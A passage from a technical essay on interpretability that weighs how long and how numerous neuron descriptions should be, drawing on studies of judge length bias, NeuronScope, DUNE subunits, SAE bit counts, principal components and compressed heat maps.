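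Could length explain these wins? Merging many descriptions into one could well produce a longer text, and swapping the order gives no protection, because the longer description is longer in either position. Let b be the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the longer description whatever it contains, and let w be the share that the longer one would win on content alone. Ignoring ties, the longer description wins a share

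b + (1 − b) × w

of comparisons. If the two descriptions are equally good, w is 0.5, and a b of 0.3 is enough to give a win rate of 65%.

But a fixed preference for length should help about as much on strong texts as on weak ones, so it cannot easily explain why ROTATE roughly tied with the concise descriptions on the strongest texts and beat them on weaker ones. A better explanation, from Avrahamy and colleagues, is that descriptions based on the strongest texts miss what the neuron responds to at moderate levels.

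The test also favours descriptions with more items because the judge saw only texts on which the neuron fires. For the image neuron that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs, "snow, dogs, cars and pianos" would beat "snow and skiing" on a picture of a dog, and the false items "cars" and "pianos" would never count against it. Such comparisons reward recall and ignore precision, even when the judge is unbiased. To correct this, the researcher would also have to show the judge texts on which the neuron does not fire and ask which description better predicts that.

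Transluce's descriptions have also received higher automated scores than human-written ones, according to Avrahamy and colleagues. This isn't clear evidence about length either, because Transluce's method scores several candidates automatically, whereas a person may write only one description. Suppose a neuron has 20 equally good candidates whose measured scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest score will be about 0.075 above the mean on average. Scoring the chosen description again on new text would remove this advantage.

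Researchers can measure length bias by giving the judge pairs of descriptions that make the same claim at different lengths. The rating form of Lee and colleagues contains such a pair, "words related to retail and stores" and "words and phrases related to retail and stores". A judge with no length bias should choose each about half the time. If a judge chooses the longer one 65% of the time over many such pairs, b is 0.3. Researchers could also use these pairs to test whether telling the judge to ignore length makes a difference.

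### An experiment that varies length alone

None of these comparisons changes only the length of the description. The Occam's razor instruction may have changed how general the descriptions were, Lee and colleagues changed the explainer's input, and ROTATE changed the whole procedure. Joining three labels in LINE comes closest to changing only length, but it adds whole concepts, so it can't show what happens when a description of the same concept becomes more precise.

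A controlled experiment would start with randomly chosen units, because choosing the units with the best existing descriptions would favour the method that wrote those descriptions. Lee and colleagues found this bias when they selected neurons for which OpenAI's descriptions had scored above 0.35. With GPT-4 as the explainer, OpenAI's format came first on these neurons, but the advantage disappeared on fully random ones.

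It would also help to include some artificial units whose activations follow a known rule, such as the 19 "neuron puzzles" that OpenAI's researchers designed. A researcher can then check whether each word added to a description is correct instead of relying only on a score.

For each unit, the same explainer would read the same evidence, including firing examples from the whole activation range and some near misses. It would then write descriptions of at most 3, 8, 15 and 30 words. Explainers don't always keep to word limits, so a program could count the words and reject any description that is too long.

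A short description can differ from a longer one because it omits something or because it gives a different hypothesis about the unit. To tell which, the researcher could have the explainer write one set of short descriptions from the evidence and make another by shortening its own 30-word descriptions without seeing the evidence again. The shortened descriptions can then contain only what the longer ones said. If the descriptions written from the evidence do better, the explainer is choosing a better hypothesis because of the word limit.

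The experiment also needs descriptions in which length and accuracy vary separately. For the "stop" unit, they could look like this:

| | Fits every "stop" | Fits only the firing ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | any use of "stop" whatsoever | "stop" after "don't" or "can't" |
| 14 words | any occurrence of the English word "stop", in whatever sentence or context it appears | the word "stop" when the word immediately before it is either "don't" or "can't" |

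A good scorer should do better with the right-hand column and equally well with both rows. If it does worse with the bottom row, the extra words make the description harder to use. If a judge model rates the bottom row higher, it is biased toward longer descriptions.

The main measure should be how well a person or model can predict the unit's firing on held-out texts, because a prediction is right or wrong regardless of how the description is written. The test set would include texts that cover all firing strengths, random texts and hard negatives, weighted by how common each kind is, with precision and recall reported separately. A strong language model could make most of the predictions. People would do the same task for a subset of units. Each person would see only one description of each unit, so that having read the long one couldn't help them predict from the short one. Timing them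 would show how much longer they take for each added word.

How many units this takes depends on how much the effect of length differs between them. Suppose the difference in score between the 8-word and 30-word descriptions has a standard deviation of 0.15 across units. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

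(2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441 units.

With 50 units, which is more realistic for human scorers, only average differences of about 0.06 or more would be likely to show up.

Researchers should repeat the whole experiment with a weaker and a stronger explainer. Lee and colleagues found that a better layout helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4, and word limits could also affect weak and strong explainers differently. Given 30 words, a weak explainer might add accidental details, while a strong one might add the right qualifier.

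An average over all units could still hide an effect of length, because longer descriptions might help polysemantic units and harm simple ones. The researcher should therefore report how many units did best at each limit. They should choose each unit's best limit on one half of the test texts and score it on the other, since the best of four noisy scores will look better than it is.

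## Several short descriptions, or fewer explanations for the whole network

A researcher can describe a polysemantic unit by raising the word limit, writing several short descriptions, or dividing the unit into parts and describing each part. The last two methods produce shorter descriptions but more of them.

Suppose 1,000 units have labels of 23 words each. If researchers split every unit into eight parts and give each part a five-word label, the total rises from 23,000 words to 40,000. It would fall only if the new labels averaged fewer than three words. But few people read the whole list. Someone who wants to understand the network's response to one text needs only the labels of the parts that fire on it. They read 5 words instead of 23 if one of a unit's eight parts fires, but 40 if all eight do. Splitting therefore saves this reader time only when most parts do not fire on most inputs.

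### Several descriptions of one neuron

The method in *NeuronScope* leaves each neuron as it is and lists the things it responds to:

1. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and drafts long explanations that include every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits the drafts into statements with one condition each.
3. A clustering program groups statements with similar meanings and keeps the most central one from each group.
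4. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining statement in up to five rounds, with eight versions per round. The program keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

The study covered three language models, with 200 frequently active neurons from each of four layers. The table gives simulation scores, averaged over the layers.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score without step 4 | Score with step 4 |
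|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Step 4 raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. It changes only the wording, so both columns of scores come from the same number of descriptions per neuron. The gain is evidence that rewriting descriptions helps, but it doesn't show whether having several of them does. Testing that would require giving each neuron a single description, rewriting it in the same way, and comparing the scores. The Llama neurons have twice as many descriptions as the others and the lowest scores, though they may be harder to describe.

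Some of the gain may also be luck, because step 4 picks the best of up to 40 versions. Scores rose over the first few rounds and levelled off after about five, but the best of a growing number of random scores would rise and level off in the same way.

In the paper's worked example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, three drafts became 16 statements and then six descriptions. Rewriting expanded those six from about 95 words in total to about 146. For instance, "The '#' symbol appears in Python code comments" became "the '#' character specifically marking the start of a comment within Python code". The six also overlap, since two concern comments and two concern faulty or unfinished code. Yet none of them mentions words such as "calculate" and "compute", which the first draft was entirely about.

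Another neuron got three descriptions that differ in breadth rather than meaning: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world, which covers the other two. An older method had given this neuron a single description, which named eight American towns and noted that a university or a state often appears nearby. That description is longer than any of the three new ones, but a reader could predict more from it.

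A reader will probably take a list of descriptions to mean "any of these", and on that reading one broad entry makes the whole list imprecise. For the invented "stop" unit, the list "stop after don't" and "stop after can't" has a precision of 1.0. Adding "the word stop" as a third entry lowers the precision to 0.1 without raising recall.

### Splitting the neuron itself

When a neuron with six descriptions fires, the reader doesn't know which one applies. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the neuron into subunits, each with its own activation.

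A neuron first computes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. The method assumes that when a neuron responds to different things, different units in the previous layer are responsible. It has four steps:

1. Collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. In the main experiment these were 400,000 image patches, enough to include moderate activations.
2. For each patch, calculate the contribution of every unit in the previous layer (its activation times its weight), and group patches with similar contributions.
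3. Create one subunit per group. Each weight goes to the subunit whose group clearly relies on it most, or to several if they rely on it about equally. If no group stands out, all the subunits share it.
4. Add up the subunits to recover the neuron's original value.

For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a + 3b + c, where a responds to dogs, b to violins and c to both. It can be split into a dog subunit that computes 2a + ½c and a violin subunit that computes 3b + ½c. On a picture with a = 4, b = 0 and c = 2, the dog subunit outputs 9 and the violin subunit outputs 1, which add up to 10, the neuron's original output. The two subunits always add up to exactly the original output, so the network's answers don't change.

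Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of DINOv2, an image network, and compared it with SAEs of about the same size. The table has two measures of how easy the units are to describe. One-concept correlation, which comes from Oikarinen and Weng, measures how well a unit's best single concept predicts its activation on held-out images. Coherence measures how similar a unit's 100 most activating images are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 100.

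| Units | Number | One-concept correlation | Coherence | Variance reproduced | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 768 | 0.105 | 36 | 100% | 84.3% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 6,144 | 0.300 | 51 | 89% | 82.1% |
| Archetypal SAE | 6,144 | 0.330 | 52 | 85% | 81.3% |
| DUNE subunits | about 6,100 | 0.341 | 65 | 100% | 84.3% |

Splitting the neurons more than tripled the one-concept correlation. Having more units doesn't explain this alone, because dividing each neuron's weights at random gave much worse results. But eight subunits also get eight concepts between them, while the original neuron gets one. Describing the unsplit neuron with a weighted sum of eight concepts would show how much of the gain comes from the extra concepts rather than the split.

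The number of subunits depends on how small a group the clustering program may form, so it is not a count of the neuron's meanings. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted such settings to match the size of the SAEs. With settings that produced an average of about four subunits per neuron, the program split 673 of the 768 neurons and left the rest whole.

They also applied the method to a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, with about 25 times as many subunits as neurons. The three neurons they show have 24, 19 and 24 subunits. With one description each, the whole neurons had scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 on a test of how well the description predicts firing on new text. The neuron that scored 0.93 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, so either its single description was unusually good or the test was too easy. The subunits of all three neurons are more specific, responding to patterns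 such as web styling, sports scores and cell biology. But the test used a random sample of subunits, and only 18 of these 67 got a description. A neuron split into 24 subunits also needs 24 descriptions to be written and checked.

The average results for language were less clear than those for images. One test used no descriptions and measured how well a text encoder separated passages that activate a unit from passages that do not. Subunits scored 77.3 and whole neurons 69.5, but the best SAEs scored higher than both. When Bağcı and colleagues tested descriptions, the ranking depended on the threshold for firing. Some SAEs scored higher than the subunits when the threshold was 1% of the unit's maximum activation, but the subunits scored highest at 25%, with 85.5.

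The threshold matters because most subunits have some activation on any input, which can be negative, whereas SAE features are mostly at zero. A full account of one picture therefore requires reading about eight times as many numbers as before. Subunits can also cancel out. If the dog subunit is at 5 and the violin subunit is at −5, the neuron is at zero even though the dog label fits the picture. And because the method splits each neuron separately, many neurons could each have their own dog subunit. Bağcı and colleagues note that removing duplicates would mean giving up the exact match with the original network.

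Splitting has a clearer benefit for editing. The researchers tried to make an image captioning model stop mentioning one object, such as a cake, while still describing the rest of the scene, and tested this on 2,955 picture-object pairs. With settings that removed a little over half of the target objects, edits to subunits kept 67% of the other objects in the captions, compared with 41% for edits to whole neurons. The best SAE kept 60% at a similar removal rate. The length of the list doesn't matter much for editing, because a program picks out the relevant subunits.

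### Counting the bits for active features

An SAE keeps the number of active parts low, but making it larger has a cost that a count of active features does not include. Suppose an SAE has F features, of which k are active on a given token. Someone who wants to pass on the token's activations in this form has to name each active feature, which takes log2 F bits, and state how active it is, which takes b bits. The total is

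bits per token = k × (log2 F + b)

A larger dictionary has more specialised features, so it usually needs fewer of them to reproduce the same activations, but naming each one takes more bits. The next table uses invented numbers for three SAEs that reproduce the activations equally well, with 4 bits for each feature's strength.

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per token | Bits to name one feature | Bits per token |
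|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 30 | 10 | 30 × 14 = 420 |
| 16,384 | 16 | 14 | 16 × 18 = 288 |
| 1,048,576 | 14 | 20 | 14 × 24 = 336 |

Going from 1,024 features to 16,384 removes 14 active features and adds 4 bits to each name, which shortens the total description. Going on to a million features lengthens it again, because only two more active features are removed and each name grows by another 6 bits. Someone who counted only active features would still choose the largest dictionary. The order of the k active features carries no information, so a better code could save log2 k! bits. The totals would then be 312, 244 and 300 bits, and the middle dictionary would still give the shortest description.

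In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a code for a network's activations and apply minimum description length. Among SAEs that reproduce the activations well enough, they choose the one that needs the fewest bits. They argue that optimising only for accuracy and few active features leads to extremely wide dictionaries, in which features split into ever narrower ones. On images of handwritten digits, the bit count favoured features for sizeable line segments. Features that store whole digits make the dictionary too large, and features for tiny fragments require too many to be active at once. The researchers also require that a person can understand each feature separately, without knowing which others are active.

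The same formula quantifies the difference between SAE features and DUNE's subunits. At 4 bits per activation, the 768 neurons of the DINOv2 layer take 3,072 bits per patch. An SAE with 6,144 features, 20 of them active, takes about 332 bits but loses some of the information. The subunits keep all the information, but take about 24,600 bits if a reader wants all of them.

Bits per token don't count the labels, which a reader also has to learn. With eight-word labels and 14.5 bits per word, each feature's label takes 116 bits, so the dictionary with 16,384 features needs about 1.8 million more bits of labels than the one with 1,024. The larger dictionary saves 132 bits per token, which makes up for its extra labels after about 13,500 tokens. A program that processes millions of tokens soon passes that point, but for a person who wants to understand the network's behaviour on one page of text,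 the small dictionary with broader features may be the better choice.

### Fewer directions than neurons

Researchers can also shorten the list for a whole network. At one extreme, they could write out every calculation the network performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation". They accept it as valid because it shows the actual causes of the output and could be shown to be false, but they say it is neither concise nor illuminating. A list of all neurons is shorter but may still be longer than necessary, because neurons that vary together carry much of the same information.

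Principal components remove that repetition. A principal component is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. The first captures as much as possible of the variation in the layer's activations, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares principal components with neurons in AlexNet, an early image network.

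To account for 80% of the variance in one layer of AlexNet, Dey and colleagues needed 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. Principal components capture the most variance that any given number of directions can, so the number needed could not exceed the number of neurons, but it did not have to be 66 times smaller. High variance does not necessarily affect the network's answers, so the researchers also deleted components and neurons in order of variance and measured the network's accuracy. In most layers, deleting the top components reduced accuracy more than deleting the top neurons.

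A shorter list is useful only if people can understand its entries. Dey and colleagues tested this in AlexNet by showing 22 people two rows of images for each component or neuron. One row was ordered by activation and the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the row that changed smoothly from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, so the shorter list, made up of components, was also easier to understand.

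However, a smooth change is easier to see than to describe. A component has a positive and a negative end, so its description may have to cover both. The advantage was also much smaller in the DINOv2 network that Bağcı and colleagues studied. There, 192 principal components had a one-concept correlation of 0.145, compared with 0.105 for the 768 neurons, but their coherence was slightly lower (33 against 36). The components reproduced 84% of the variance, and using them in place of the neurons lowered the network's accuracy from 84.3% to 81.8%. Using principal components therefore cut the number of units to a quarter but didn't make each one much easier to describe, unlike SAEs and DUNE, which made units easier to describe by multiplying their number.

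### Ten heat maps instead of 300

Unlike Dey and colleagues, who shortened the list for a layer, Kondapaneni and colleagues shortened the explanation of a single picture. They start with the roughly 8,000 attribution maps (heat maps, one per neuron) that a ResNet-34 network produces for a picture, keep the 300 with the highest total attribution, and compress these to ten.

They do this with non-negative matrix factorisation. The 300 maps form a table M, with one row per map and one column per pixel. The method looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

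M ≈ W × H

The ten rows of H are the new maps. Each of the 300 rows of W gives the amounts of the ten new maps in one old map. No number in W or H can be negative, so the new maps can't cancel each other out, which tends to make each of them resemble a part of the picture. If 200 of the old maps highlighted a bird's head, 80 its belly and 20 its wing, three new maps could represent all 300.

Kondapaneni and colleagues used 300 bird photographs in their test, 60 for each of five species (two waxwings and three sparrows). They outlined two to four features from the expert guide for each species, such as the cedar waxwing's yellow belly. For each feature in each photograph, they calculated the IoU with every map in the set and kept the highest value. The final score is the mean of these values.

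The full set of 300 maps had the highest mean IoU, and the ten compressed maps came second. The ten maps beat several methods that produce one map per layer of the network, which is more than ten maps in total. A larger set has more chances to score well because only the best match counts, yet using a thirtieth of the maps lowered the score only slightly. The ten maps scored higher than the 300 for two features, the cedar waxwing's belly and the white-crowned sparrow's striped head.

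Keeping only the ten most relevant neurons did much worse on every species and every feature. The maps of those neurons tended to highlight the same part of the bird, so a reader would have seen one feature several times and missed the rest. With the number of final maps fixed at ten, the match improved for all five species as the starting set grew from 10 maps to 300. Summarising more neurons therefore improved the match without giving the reader more maps to examine.

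The researchers also varied the number of final maps from 3 to 250. For most species the match improved up to about 25 maps and then got worse. More maps can worsen the match even though only the best one counts, because the method computes all the maps afresh for each number, so good maps from a smaller set may be missing from a larger one. One likely reason for the decline is that the method splits features into pieces. The guide lists the Bohemian waxwing's white wing stripes as a single feature, but the method gave the two stripes separate maps. If the stripes are equally large and each map covers one perfectly, the best IoU is only 0.5, although the two maps together cover the whole feature. The method also merged features, combining the white-crowned sparrow's orange beak and striped crown in one map. Splitting or merging the features that bird experts distinguish therefore lowers the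 score.

The network may not divide up a bird the way the guide does, because it learned only to name species. The researchers grouped similar maps across the pictures of each species. One or two groups per species matched the outlined features well, while others matched none. One of the unmatched groups showed white wing bars, which the guide mentions but nobody had outlined. For another, on the cedar waxwing, the closest text in the guide was about birds that perch on thin branches to reach fruit. If the network recognises waxwings partly by the branches they perch on, a map of the branches is accurate, even though it scores close to zero against an outline of the belly.

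Kondapaneni and colleagues chose ten maps rather than 25 because ten is closer to the number of things a person can hold in mind, but they did not test the maps on readers. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of the field, recommends judging a method along the whole curve from the most understandable explanation to the most complete one, and warns that offering only the simple end can mislead users. The experiment with 3 to 250 maps measures completeness along that curve. To measure understanding, researchers could give people 5, 10 or 25 maps of the same picture, ask them which species the network will name, and record how often they are right and how long they take. If people do as well with 25 maps as with ten, the limit of ten reduces accuracy without improving understanding.
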